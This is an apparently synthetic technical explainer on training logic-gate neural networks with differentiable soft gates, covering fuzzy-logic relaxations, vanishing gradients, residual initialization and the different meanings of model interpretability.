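# Training Fully Boolean and Logic-Gate Neural Networks, and the Search for Models Readable from End to End

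## What are logic-gate networks, and what does it mean to read one?

A logic-gate network is a machine-learning model that computes only with Boolean operations such as AND, OR and XOR. It takes bits as input, each unit combines two bits into a new one, and the bits of the last layer determine the answer. Digital chips work the same way at their lowest level, so a trained network runs very fast, which was the original motive for the design. *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2022) reported networks that classify more than a million images of handwritten digits per second on a single processor core.

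The other attraction of logic-gate networks is that anyone can write down exactly what an AND gate does. An ordinary neural network computes with millions of decimal numbers, none of which means much on its own. Some researchers therefore hope to use gates to build models, perhaps even language models, that a person can read from end to end. One obstacle is that the usual training method adjusts numbers in small steps, and no small step turns AND into XOR. The other is that "read" has several meanings, which people often confuse.

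### Boolean functions and the sixteen gates

A bit is either 0 or 1. A Boolean function takes some number of bits and returns one bit. The inputs have finitely many combinations, so a table listing the output for each one, called a truth table, defines the function completely. Two formulas with the same truth table express the same function, even if they look different.

With two inputs, A and B, the table has four rows: 00, 01, 10 and 11. The output in each row can be 0 or 1 independently of the other rows, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 ways to fill in the outputs. Any two-input gate that anyone could invent is therefore one of these:

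| Gate | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 | Output is 1 when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | never |
| A AND B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | both are 1 |
| A AND NOT B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | only A is 1 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | A is 1 |
| B AND NOT A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | only B is 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | B is 1 |
| A XOR B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | the inputs differ |
| A OR B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | at least one is 1 |
| A NOR B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | neither is 1 |
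| A XNOR B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | the inputs match |
| NOT B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | B is 0 |
| B implies A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | not (B without A) |
| NOT A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | A is 0 |
| A implies B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | not (A without B) |
| A NAND B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | at least one is 0 |
| True | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | always |

Six of the sixteen gates don't combine their two inputs. Two output a constant, two copy one input, and two invert one input. The copying gates are still useful in deep networks because they carry a bit through a layer unchanged.

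A gate with n inputs has a truth table with 2^n rows, so there are 2^(2^n) functions it could compute. That is 256 functions for three inputs and 65,536 for four. The standard training method gives each gate one trainable number per possible function. According to *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025), this has in practice limited these networks to gates with very few inputs.

### From an input to an answer

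Logic-gate networks take bits as input, so brightness values and sensor readings must first be converted. The usual method is thermometer encoding, which *Differentiable Weightless Neural Networks* (2024) describes as a set of ordered thresholds that produce a unary code. Each bit records whether the value has passed one threshold, so the ones fill up from one end as the value rises. In the example from *nanoML for Human Activity Recognition* (2025), a reading of 3 on a scale of 5 becomes 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. Ordinary binary numerals would be shorter, but a small change in value can flip several bits. Going from 3 to 4 turns 011 into 100, which flips all three bits, whereas a single step in a thermometer code flips only one.

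For small colour photographs, Petersen and colleagues used the thresholds 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 on each colour channel, so a value of 0.6 becomes 1, 1, 0. Their larger models used 31 thresholds. Equally spaced thresholds can waste many bits on rare extreme values, so *Weightless Neural Networks for Efficient Edge Inference* (2022) places them to make each interval equally probable, assuming the input follows a normal distribution. Both spacings lose information. With the three thresholds above, 0.55 and 0.7 give identical bits, so no later gate can distinguish them.

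The encoded input then passes through layers of gates. In the 2022 design, each gate takes two bits from the previous layer. The wiring is chosen pseudo-randomly before training and stays fixed, so training only selects which of the sixteen functions each gate computes. Each selection takes four bits to store, and a single random seed reproduces the wiring.

The last layer has to produce a class, such as "cat" or "the digit 7". Each class gets its own group of output gates, and its score is the number of gates in that group that output a 1. The class with the highest score is the prediction. With 1,000 output gates split evenly among ten classes, each score is between 0 and 100. Using only one gate per class would work poorly, because several gates could output a 1, with nothing to rank their classes.

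A network of three gates is small enough to run by hand. In *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2024) build their models from trees of the form f3(f1(a1, a2), f2(a3, a4)), where two gates each combine a pair of bits and a third combines the results. Suppose the input is two grey pixels, each encoded with thresholds 0.25 and 0.5. Bits a1 and a2 record whether the left pixel exceeds each threshold, and a3 and a4 do the same for the right pixel. In this example, f1 and f2 are both "A AND NOT B", and f3 is XOR.

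If the left pixel is 0.8, then a1 = 1 and a2 = 1, so f1 returns 0. If the right pixel is 0.3, then a3 = 1 and a4 = 0, so f2 returns 1. The inputs to f3 then differ, so the network outputs 1. f1 and f2 each test whether one pixel is mid-grey (above 0.25 but not above 0.5), and the network tests whether exactly one of the two pixels is mid-grey.

Replacing f1 with XOR changes nothing on real inputs, because the two gates differ only on row 01, which would require a pixel to exceed 0.5 without exceeding 0.25. So a gate's label can be exactly right without being the only correct description of what the gate does on real inputs.

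### The difference from a binary neural network

Like logic-gate networks, binary neural networks run on efficient binary arithmetic, but they are ordinary neural networks at very low precision. Each unit still multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results. The weights are limited to values such as −1 and +1, which lets the hardware multiply with XNOR and add by counting ones. Training changes the weights but not these operations, which are the same in every unit. A logic-gate network has no weights, and training instead sets the operation each gate performs.

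Binary networks and logic-gate networks both become circuits of gates on a chip. Petersen and colleagues estimate that one multiply-and-add step in a binary network takes about eight gates, and its weight has only two possible states, whereas a single learned gate has sixteen. Reading a binary unit with 500 inputs means following a weighted vote among 500 bits, while reading a gate means reading a truth table with four rows.

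### How neural networks learn

Training starts from a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are on a set of examples. Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeated small corrections. For each trainable number w it finds the slope of the loss with respect to w, then moves w a little way downhill:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where L is the loss and η is a small step size. This needs slopes that exist and are not zero. A gate on bits supplies neither, since its output either stays put or jumps, and a choice among sixteen functions is not a quantity with a slope. The standard remedy swaps in soft gates during training, which accept and return values between 0 and 1.

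Backpropagation finds all the slopes in one pass, starting at the loss and working backward through the layers with the chain rule of calculus. The slope for a number deep inside the network is therefore built from products of the slopes between it and the output. These products can shrink quickly, so ten factors of one half multiply to less than a thousandth.

Softmax turns any list of numbers into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each number and divides each result by the sum of the results, so p_i = e^(w_i) / Σ_j e^(w_j). The numbers 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. During training, Petersen and colleagues give each gate sixteen such numbers, called gate logits, and softmax converts them into a probability for each of the sixteen functions.

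The sigmoid does a related job for a single number, mapping any x into the range between 0 and 1 by the formula σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). Its slope is steepest at x = 0, where it equals 0.25, and falls to about 0.018 by x = 4. When x is far from 0 in either direction, the sigmoid is saturated, meaning its output is close to 0 or 1 and gradient descent has almost no slope to follow.

### The parts of a transformer

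Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position. This vector is called the residual stream. Each layer reads from it and adds its output back, so later layers receive what earlier layers added. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a probability for each possible next token.

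Each block of the model has two kinds of layer. One kind, attention, moves information between positions. For every token, it scores the tokens up to that point, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and takes a weighted average of vectors called values. The weights are fairly easy to inspect because they show where the information comes from, but the values are not.

The feed-forward layer processes each position separately and holds most of the parameters. Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, gives its standard form as

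FFN(x) = W_o · GELU(W_in · x)

Here x is the vector at one position. The matrix W_in mixes its entries into a larger set of hidden units, GELU is a smooth function that mostly suppresses negative values and passes large positive ones, and W_o maps the result back to the size of x. You can't tell from this formula what a hidden unit is for. Oskin replaces GELU units with pairs of sigmoid outputs A and B, combined as A · B for "A and B" or A · (1 − B) for "A and not B". These units use fuzzy logic, which works on degrees of truth between 0 and 1, unlike the hard gates in the table above.

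Perplexity is the usual measure of language models. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability the model gave to the actual next token. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20, as if it were guessing among twenty equally likely options. Lower is better, and 1 would be perfect prediction. A low perplexity shows that a model fits the text well, but Oskin points out that this is not a measure of reasoning.

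### Three meanings of "readable"

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that many papers declare their models interpretable without explaining what they mean by it. The habit has survived. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) describes a trained logic network as one whose decisions "can be interpreted directly". That could be any of these claims:

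- Every operation in the model has an exact logical form.
- Every unit's inputs mean something that a person can name.
- A person can follow the whole computation.

A hard gate always has an exact logical form, because training can only make it one of the sixteen Boolean functions of two inputs. A fuzzy unit also has an exact formula, but its logical meaning is less clear. If A = 0.6 and B = 0.5, for example, their product is 0.3, and it is not obvious what "A and B, to degree 0.3" means. With either kind of unit, knowing the form of every operation does not guarantee that the inputs can be named or that a person can follow the computation.

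Nameable inputs are close to what Lipton calls decomposability, where each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) stresses that this requires every input to be readily interpretable, and that not every model qualifies. In an image network with random wiring, a first-layer gate might compute "red above 0.5 in the top left corner, and not blue above 0.25 near the bottom edge", which is odd but can be put into words. Two layers later, a gate might take the XOR of two bits that each depend on four such threshold tests scattered over the image. The XOR is still exact, but its inputs may not match any concept.

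In ordinary networks, too, a unit need not match a human concept, because single neurons often respond to several unrelated kinds of feature (*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2025). Using logical units doesn't by itself fix this. Oskin found that his fuzzy layer supplied a rule for combining operands, but the operands didn't generally have a single meaning. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) distinguishes detecting, where a unit responds cleanly to something, from naming, where what the unit writes out corresponds to a word.

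Units are easier to name when the inputs already have names, as in the small networks of *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks for Time-Series Classification* (2025), whose inputs are a few named statistics compared with learned thresholds. In *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) instead define a unit by the tokens on which it holds and the rules that use it as an input. This definition is precise, but a person may still have no word for the unit.

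Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person could take the input and the model and step through every calculation in reasonable time. Simulatability depends more on a model's size than on its type. He argues that long rule lists and deep decision trees can be less transparent than a compact neural network, and *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) likewise notes that nobody could work out a decision in their head from a very large number of simple rules. A person can also trace a whole computation without knowing what its output is about, as with three gates whose input bits are of unknown origin.

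The larger digit classifier of Petersen and colleagues has 384,000 gates, which is tiny by the standards of modern AI. A person working through one gate per second without stopping would need almost four and a half days to process a single image.

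## How can gradient descent train a network of logic gates?

Hard gates have no useful slope, and the choice of gate is discrete. *Silicon Aware Neural Networks* (2026) treats these as separate obstacles with different remedies.

An AND gate with inputs 1 and 0 outputs 0. It isn't defined for an input of 0.01. If it rounded its inputs, the output would stay at 0 until the second input reached 0.5, then jump to 1. The slope would be zero on both sides of the jump and undefined at the jump. Smooth gates would remove this obstacle but not the other one.

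To make gradient descent possible, Petersen and colleagues replaced each gate with a smooth formula and each choice of gate with a weighted mixture of all sixteen two-input gates.

### Why not simply search?

A network of G gates with fixed wiring has 16^G possible settings. The three-gate example in the previous section has 4,096, which a computer can try in an instant. Ten gates have about 1.1 trillion. The smaller of the two digit classifiers from 2022 has 48,000 gates, so its number of settings has about 57,800 digits. Many settings compute the same function (inverting one gate's output changes nothing if the gates after it compensate), but there are still too many distinct functions to try them all.

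Evolutionary search instead makes a random change to a circuit, keeps the change if the new circuit scores at least as well, and repeats. This requires no slopes and works on small problems. *From MNIST to ImageNet* (2025) notes that earlier genetic programming could construct circuits from truth tables but scaled poorly, and Petersen and colleagues call evolutionary training infeasible for larger models.

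Part of the reason is that a score may give no partial credit. *Runtime Analysis of Cartesian Genetic Programming in Evolving Boolean Functions* (Dang, Kalkreuth and Opris, 2026) studies a simple evolutionary algorithm that rewires a circuit and scores it on the complete truth table. The score does give partial credit when the target is the AND of ten inputs and the circuit consists of AND gates. A circuit that uses five of the inputs is wrong on 31 of the 1,024 rows, and one that uses six is wrong on 15. Every added input improves the score, and the expected number of trials grows only polynomially, at most in proportion to nD⁴ for n inputs and D available gates.

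If the target is the XOR of ten inputs and the circuit consists of XOR gates, every incorrect circuit is wrong on exactly 512 of the 1,024 rows of the truth table, so leaving out one input scores the same as leaving out nine. An evolutionary search therefore wanders at random, and Dang and colleagues proved that it almost certainly needs a number of trials exponential in the number of inputs. Their proof covers one simple algorithm with barely more gates than the minimum, so it doesn't rule out evolution in general. They also cite practical successes of evolution, including complex approximate circuits and cryptographic functions.

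A broader problem is that each trial gives only a single score for the whole circuit, whereas one backward pass through 48,000 soft gates gives a separate slope for each of their 768,000 logits.

### From bits to probabilities

In the relaxed network, each connection carries a number between 0 and 1, the probability that its bit is 1. A gate takes two such probabilities, a and b, and returns the probability that its output is 1, assuming the inputs are independent.

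Under that assumption, the four rows of the truth table have these probabilities:

- 00: (1 − a)(1 − b)
- 01: (1 − a)b
- 10: a(1 − b)
- 11: ab

The soft gate adds up the rows where the hard gate outputs a 1. AND has one such row, OR has three and XOR has two:

AND(a, b) = ab

OR(a, b) = (1 − a)b + a(1 − b) + ab = a + b − ab

XOR(a, b) = (1 − a)b + a(1 − b) = a + b − 2ab

The same method gives all sixteen gates. For example, NOT A becomes 1 − a, and "A implies B" becomes 1 − a + ab. When a and b are exactly 0 or 1, one row of the truth table has probability 1 and the others have probability 0, so each formula reproduces its gate's output. The soft and hard gates can therefore differ only when an input is between 0 and 1.

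The slope of each formula with respect to a is b for AND, 1 − b for OR, and 1 − 2b for XOR. Raising a makes AND more likely to be 1 only to the extent that b is likely to be 1. The XOR slope changes sign at b = 0.5, because raising a makes the inputs more likely to differ if b is probably 0 and more likely to match if b is probably 1. At b = 0.5 the slope is zero, so gradient descent gets no information through the XOR gate about which way to change a.

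### From a choice to a mixture

Smooth gates alone don't make the network trainable. As Petersen and colleagues point out, the formulas contain no adjustable numbers, and with bits as input they would still produce only 0s and 1s. Each unit therefore computes all sixteen soft gates and takes a weighted average:

output = Σ p_i · f_i(a, b)

Here f_i is the formula for gate i, and p_i is its softmax probability, computed from the unit's sixteen gate logits. The logits start as random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and gradient descent then adjusts them. Raising one logit slightly moves the unit a little closer to that gate and away from the others, whereas a hard choice of gate doesn't allow such small steps. Some later versions, including the one in *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks* (2026), add a temperature,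 a number that rescales the logits before the softmax to make the mixture sharper or flatter.

During training, the end of the network sums the soft outputs in each class's group, whereas the finished network counts ones. A second softmax turns the sums into class probabilities, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Every step from the logits to the loss is smooth, so backpropagation works as usual.

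After training, a hardening step keeps the gate with the largest logit in each unit and discards the other fifteen, and the network then runs on bits. This method is still standard, and *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks* (2026) starts from the same mixture and hardening step.

Every soft gate is a constant plus multiples of a, b and ab, so any average of soft gates has the same form. Four coefficients therefore determine the mixture's output, even though it has sixteen logits. *LILogic Net* (2025) saves computation by using a fixed matrix to convert the sixteen probabilities into these coefficients, so each unit evaluates one formula instead of sixteen.

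This also means that different mixtures can give identical outputs during training. An equal mixture of AND and OR outputs (a + b)/2, because the ab terms cancel. An equal mixture of the two copying gates, "A" and "B", also outputs (a + b)/2. Yet hardening would turn the first mixture into AND or OR and the second into a copy of one input.

### One unit by hand

Suppose a unit has inputs a = 0.8 and b = 0.6. Its probabilities are 0.5 for AND, 0.3 for OR and 0.2 for XOR, and the other thirteen gates have probabilities close enough to zero to ignore. The three soft gates output:

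- AND: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48
- OR: 0.8 + 0.6 − 0.48 = 0.92
- XOR: 0.8 + 0.6 − 0.96 = 0.44

The unit's output is therefore 0.5 × 0.48 + 0.3 × 0.92 + 0.2 × 0.44 = 0.604.

Backpropagation needs two kinds of slope from this unit. The slope with respect to an input tells the earlier layers how to change. For a, it is the weighted average of the three gate slopes:

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × (−0.2) = 0.38

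The XOR term is negative because b is more likely to be 1 than 0. The unit multiplies any slope arriving from the loss by 0.38 before passing it back along a. Such multiplications, repeated over many layers, are one source of the vanishing gradients that limit deep networks.

The slopes with respect to the logits determine how the unit itself changes. For softmax, the slope for gate i works out to p_i × (f_i − output), which compares what the gate would output on its own with what the mixture outputs:

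- AND: 0.5 × (0.48 − 0.604) = −0.062
- OR: 0.3 × (0.92 − 0.604) = 0.095
- XOR: 0.2 × (0.44 − 0.604) = −0.033

The three slopes sum to zero because the probabilities must always sum to 1. A gate with a tiny probability also has a tiny slope, so training is slow to raise that probability again.

Now suppose the loss has a slope of −1 with respect to this output, so raising the output lowers the loss, and the step size is 1. Gradient descent adds the three slopes to the logits. The probabilities move to about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, and the output rises from 0.604 to 0.618. If the same example and loss slope recur at each step, OR overtakes AND on the fourth step. Hardening would produce an AND gate before that step and an OR gate after it, although the soft output barely changes.

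Hardening the original mixture can change the output that later layers receive. On the bits a = 1 and b = 0, AND gives 0 while OR and XOR give 1, so the soft unit outputs 0.5. The hardened unit is an AND gate and outputs 0, so later layers that had adapted to 0.5 now receive 0. If AND had a probability of 0.99 instead, the soft output would be at most 0.01, and hardening would barely change it.

### When two inputs share an ancestor

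The independence assumption fails when the same earlier signal reaches a gate by two routes. If both inputs of an AND gate carry the same signal, which is 1 with probability 0.5, the output is also 1 with probability 0.5, but the product rule gives 0.25. If one route inverts the signal, the output is always 0, but the product rule still gives 0.25.

A less obvious case comes from *Fault tree reliability analysis via squarefree polynomials* (2023), which calculates how likely a system is to fail from the failure probabilities of its parts. Two OR gates, "a or b" and "b or c", feed an AND gate, and all three inputs are 1 with probability 0.5. Each OR gate is 1 with probability 0.75, so the product rule gives 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625. The correct answer is 0.625, because multiplying the two OR formulas produces b² terms, as though b had to come up 1 twice. Replacing b² with b corrects the error,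 since "b and b" is b. Exact methods of this kind must keep track of every shared signal, which takes a lot of computation in large circuits.

Circuit designers have known about this for decades, and they use the term reconvergence for the point where two branches of one signal meet. *RENESIS* (2026), a method for designing low-energy circuits, reports that the independence error appears only at such points. In a circuit with six signals and one reconvergence, the estimate for one signal was off by 7.7%. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) treats the same gate-by-gate rule as a quick way to estimate a circuit's behaviour, and gives a similar example in which the rule fails when two AND gates share an input.

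The problem is narrower in a logic-gate network than these examples suggest. During training, each image enters as definite bits, and 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, so two branches can share an input bit without causing any error. Uncertainty enters only through units that still mix several gates. The soft network's output exactly equals the average output of the hard networks produced by drawing one gate for each unit according to its probabilities, unless an undecided unit reaches some later gate by two routes. The error disappears as each unit settles on one gate.

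Shared units are also rare in a wide, shallow network. The larger digit classifier has six layers of 64,000 gates. Each input to a last-layer gate comes from a fifth-layer gate, which depends on at most 30 gates in earlier layers. With uniformly random wiring, the chance that the two inputs share any of these earlier gates is roughly 0.5%. Sharing is almost certain in the smallest networks from 2022, which have only 12 gates per layer.

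Where signals meet again, the error can send gradient descent in the wrong direction. *DEFT* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses the same soft gates to search for input patterns that expose manufacturing faults in chips. In one of its examples, no pattern can expose the fault, but the soft circuit still has a slope of 1 − 2x, as if changing x would help. *DEFT* therefore also runs the hard circuit and ignores the slope whenever the hard circuit fails to detect the fault. It also averages over many random draws of the inputs. Within each draw, a shared signal has the same value on every branch, so the average preserves some of the correlation that the product rule discards. Li and colleagues say that the averaging reduces the error but doesn't make the soft circuit exact.

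### Other ways to make logic smooth

The product rule is one of many t-norms, the functions used in fuzzy logic to extend AND to values between 0 and 1. A t-norm is any function of two such values that doesn't depend on their order or grouping, never falls when an input rises, and returns the other input when one input is 1. Every t-norm therefore agrees with AND on bits. Each has a matching OR, obtained by inverting both inputs and the output.

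| Family | AND | OR | Slope of AND with respect to a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | ab | a + b − ab | b |
| Gödel | min(a, b) | max(a, b) | 1 if a is the smaller input, 0 if it is the larger |
| Łukasiewicz | max(a + b − 1, 0) | min(a + b, 1) | 1 if a + b is above 1, 0 if it is below |
| Drastic | min(a, b) if either input is 1, otherwise 0 | max(a, b) if either input is 0, otherwise 1 | 0 whenever both inputs are strictly between 0 and 1 |

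None of these formulas solves the problem of shared ancestors. When a is 0.5, Gödel's minimum correctly gives 0.5 for "a and a", but it also gives 0.5 for "a and not a", which should be 0. The Łukasiewicz rule correctly gives 0 for "a and not a", but it also gives 0 for "a and a", which should be 0.5. No formula that takes only the two numbers can get both right, because the inputs are 0.5 and 0.5 in both cases and the correct answers differ.

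The choice of family matters more for the slopes. In *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020) compared the families in a related setting, where logical rules about the world form part of the loss for an ordinary neural network, and found that many common operators were highly unsuitable for learning. The drastic operators are the clearest failure, because their slope is zero unless an input is exactly 0 or 1, and a sigmoid or softmax output never is.

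Łukasiewicz slopes are strong where they are non-zero, but with two inputs they are zero on half of the possible values. For an AND of n inputs, the slope is non-zero on only 1/n! of the possible combinations, which is 1 in 120 for five inputs. Gödel slopes don't shrink as they pass through many layers, because they are always 1 or 0. But only one input of each operator receives a non-zero gradient, and a tiny change can switch which one. In a test on "(a or b) and (not a or c)", gradient-based optimization with Gödel operators found a best solution from 88.8% of random starting points. From the others it could get stuck, with the value of a moving back and forth across 0.5.

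The product rule has a smoother slope but a different weakness. If a and b are both 0.1, "a and b" is almost certainly false, and a learner trying to make it true needs a large slope, but the slope with respect to each input is only 0.1. Van Krieken and colleagues consider this a poor learning strategy for AND, but they find the product version of OR sensible because its slope with respect to a is 1 − b, which is largest when b is low.

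Implications add another difficulty, because a false one can be corrected on either side. If the rule is "ravens are black" and the network classifies a bird as a non-black raven, either the species or the colour may be wrong. Here a is the truth value of "the bird is a raven" and b is the truth value of "the bird is black". The Gödel implication returns 1 when a is no greater than b and returns b otherwise, so its slope with respect to a is always zero and training could correct only the colour. The product formula 1 − a + ab has a slope with respect to both a and b, so training could correct either.

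These findings carry over only partly to logic-gate networks. The slopes of the individual gates are the same, but under Gödel's rules a unit that mixes AND with OR would send some signal to both inputs, whereas either gate alone sends it to only one. Petersen and colleagues list eight alternatives to the product rule but use the product rule in all their experiments.

### The 2022 experiments

Petersen and colleagues gave most of their networks four to eight layers, with the same number of gates in each. They trained with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that rescales each slope by its recent typical size, at a constant learning rate of 0.01. The rescaling mattered because plain gradient descent could become ineffective in deeper networks. Even with Adam, slopes began to vanish at around eight to ten layers.

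Their main test was MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The table compares their two logic-gate networks with ordinary neural networks of similar accuracy, with results averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Accuracy | Storage | Time per image, one processor thread | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic-gate network, 48,000 gates | 97.69% | 23 KB | 0.625 µs | 1.8 hours |
| Ordinary network, 118,282 parameters | 97.92% | 462 KB | 14 µs | 0.3 hours |
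| Logic-gate network, 384,000 gates | 98.47% | 188 KB | 7 µs | 5.3 hours |
| Ordinary network, 22.6 million parameters | 98.40% | 86 MB | 2,200 µs | 0.4 hours |

The two larger models are about equally accurate, since the 0.07-point difference between them is about as large as the variation between runs. The larger logic-gate network is more than 300 times as fast as its counterpart, but the comparison overstates its advantage, because an ordinary network with half a percent of that counterpart's parameters is nearly as accurate. The smaller logic-gate network is about 22 times as fast as its counterpart. Some of the speed advantage comes from packing 64 images into one 64-bit integer, so that a single processor instruction applies a gate to all of them.

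Binary neural networks are closer competitors. FINN, the fastest in the comparison at this accuracy, took 0.641 µs per image on a specialized chip and needed more than 5 million bit operations. The larger logic-gate network needed 384,000 bit operations, and Petersen and colleagues estimated that it would take 0.05 µs per image on a graphics processor. A network trained by evolution, which used more general functions such as sines and steps, reached only 94.2% accuracy.

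Logic-gate networks are fast to run but slower to train, because during training each unit evaluates sixteen formulas in decimal arithmetic. The larger digit classifier took 13 times as long to train as the ordinary network. The largest model for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, had 5.12 million gates and took 90 hours to train. It reached 62.14% accuracy, against 60.78% for a model a quarter of its size and 74.3% for the best conventional fully connected network in the comparison.

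All these accuracies are for the hardened networks. Petersen and colleagues observed that most units had converged to a single gate by the end of training, and hardening reduced accuracy on MNIST by less than 0.1 percentage points. Researchers later found much larger drops on harder data.

They also counted which gates a four-layer CIFAR-10 network had selected. AND, OR and their inverted forms were especially common in the first layer, and XOR and XNOR were the most frequent gates in the last. The two middle layers contained more gates that copy or invert one input. Constants and implications were rare throughout.

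## Why do deep logic-gate networks stop learning?

A gate reads two bits, so a gate in layer D can depend on at most 2^D bits of the input. In a four-layer network for CIFAR-10, each output gate therefore depends on at most 16 of the 9,216 bits that encode an image with three thresholds per colour value. An output gate can depend on the whole image only if the network has at least 14 layers. Broad classes of functions also need exponentially larger circuits when depth is too restricted, according to a circuit-theory result cited in *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks* (An, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

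Extra layers often make logic-gate networks worse. Petersen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that earlier networks had performed well only up to six layers. *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks* still lists vanishing gradients and lower accuracy after hardening among the problems of depth, and *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* is motivated by the way gradients weaken through stacked relaxations. These networks mostly just stop improving, unlike the transformers discussed in a later section, whose loss can suddenly rise and stay high.

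### An undecided gate passes back almost nothing

A mixture of gates has a truth table too, but with fractional entries. Let q00 be the total probability of the gates that output 1 on row 00, and define q01, q10 and q11 in the same way. The unit's output is then

output = q00(1 − a)(1 − b) + q01(1 − a)b + q10 · a(1 − b) + q11 · ab

These four numbers are the unit's expected truth table. The slope with respect to a is

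slope in a = (q10 − q00)(1 − b) + (q11 − q01)b

Here q10 − q00 is the change in output when a goes from 0 to 1 while b is 0, and q11 − q01 is the same change while b is 1. The slope is the average of these two changes, weighted by the probability of each value of b. For the unit in the previous section (0.5 AND, 0.3 OR, 0.2 XOR, with b = 0.6), the expected truth table is 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.8, so the slope is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.38, as before.

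All four entries lie between 0 and 1, so the slope cannot exceed 1 in size. A single path through the network can therefore weaken the training signal but never amplify it.

Suppose all sixteen gates are equally probable. On each row, eight of them output 1 and eight output 0, so every entry is 1/2 and both differences are zero. The unit outputs 1/2 whatever its inputs are, and it passes no gradient back to them.

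The random initialization used in 2022 starts close to this point. The slope at b = 0.5 is typically around 0.15, with a random sign. Petersen and colleagues similarly found that each gate in a freshly initialized network multiplied the gradient norm (the overall size of the gradient) by between 0.1 and 0.2. At 0.15 per layer, about six billionths of the gradient remains after ten layers. Each gate feeds two later gates on average, and the gradients from both add up, but twice 0.15 is still far below 1.

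The same factor also shrinks changes in the forward direction. If a changes by 1, the next value changes by 0.15 and the one after that by about 0.02. Different images therefore produce nearly identical values in the deep layers, mostly near 0.5, so those layers have little to learn from.

Small gradients do little harm, because Adam rescales them by dividing by their recent magnitude. But the divisor normally includes a constant of about 10⁻⁸ to avoid division by zero, so gradients far below that constant barely move the logits. In *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues measured an average gradient norm of 10⁻³⁴ after 40 layers of randomly initialized gates.

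They attribute this to cancellation between opposite gates. Each of the sixteen gates has a negated partner with the opposite slope, as with AND, whose slope is b, and NAND, whose slope is −b. Each pair affects the unit's slope only through the difference between its two gates' probabilities, and a random start makes those probabilities similar on average.

A unit that has settled on one gate can also block the signal passed back through it for some inputs. The slope of AND with respect to a is zero when b = 0, and the slope of OR is zero when b = 1. These zero slopes are correct, because changing a doesn't change the gate's output in those cases.

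### Starting every gate as a copy

Petersen and colleagues reduced the problem in 2024 by starting each gate as a near-copy of its first input. They call this residual initialization, after the residual connections of ordinary networks, which add a layer's input to its output. Logic gates copy the input instead because they can't add. The logit for "A", the gate that copies the first input, starts at 5 and the logits for the other fifteen gates start at 0. This gives "A" a probability of about 90% and each other gate under 0.7%.

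Take exactly 90% for "A" and split the rest evenly. On rows 00 and 01, "A" outputs 0, so the only contributions come from eight of the unlikely gates, and q00 and q01 are both 0.053. On rows 10 and 11, "A" contributes 0.9 and seven unlikely gates contribute the rest, so q10 and q11 are both 0.947. The slope in a is therefore

0.893(1 − b) + 0.893b = 0.893

whatever b is. Over ten layers, 0.893¹⁰ ≈ 0.32, so almost a third of the signal survives along this path. The slope in b is zero at the start, because changing b has no effect on any of the four entries, so the signal initially runs back through the first inputs only.

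Pass-through initialization raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 76.18% with random initialization to 84.99%, in a convolutional network (one that slides small trees of gates across the image) with 15 trainable layers. Without pass-through initialization, training was unstable and didn't converge. A gate that still copies its input after training adds no logic to a chip, because it needs only a wire.

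A larger starting logit z preserves more of the signal but makes the gates harder to change. The slope is (e^z − 1)/(e^z + 15), which is about 0.90 for z = 5 and 0.54 for z = 3. Ten layers with a slope of 0.54 leave about 0.2% of the signal. At z = 8 the slope is 0.995, but each of the other gates has a probability of 0.03%. As the previous section showed, the gradient for a gate's logit is proportional to that gate's probability, so training would hardly ever move a unit away from copying.

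Copying is the only gate that works when every unit starts with the same one. Rüttgers and colleagues tried the others in networks of up to 40 layers. With AND everywhere, the values soon approach 0, because two inputs of 0.5 give 0.25 and two of 0.25 give about 0.06. The slopes shrink with the values. OR everywhere pushes the values towards 1. With XOR, small uncertainties build up until the values approach 0.5, where its slope is zero. A copying gate has a slope of 1 at any value.

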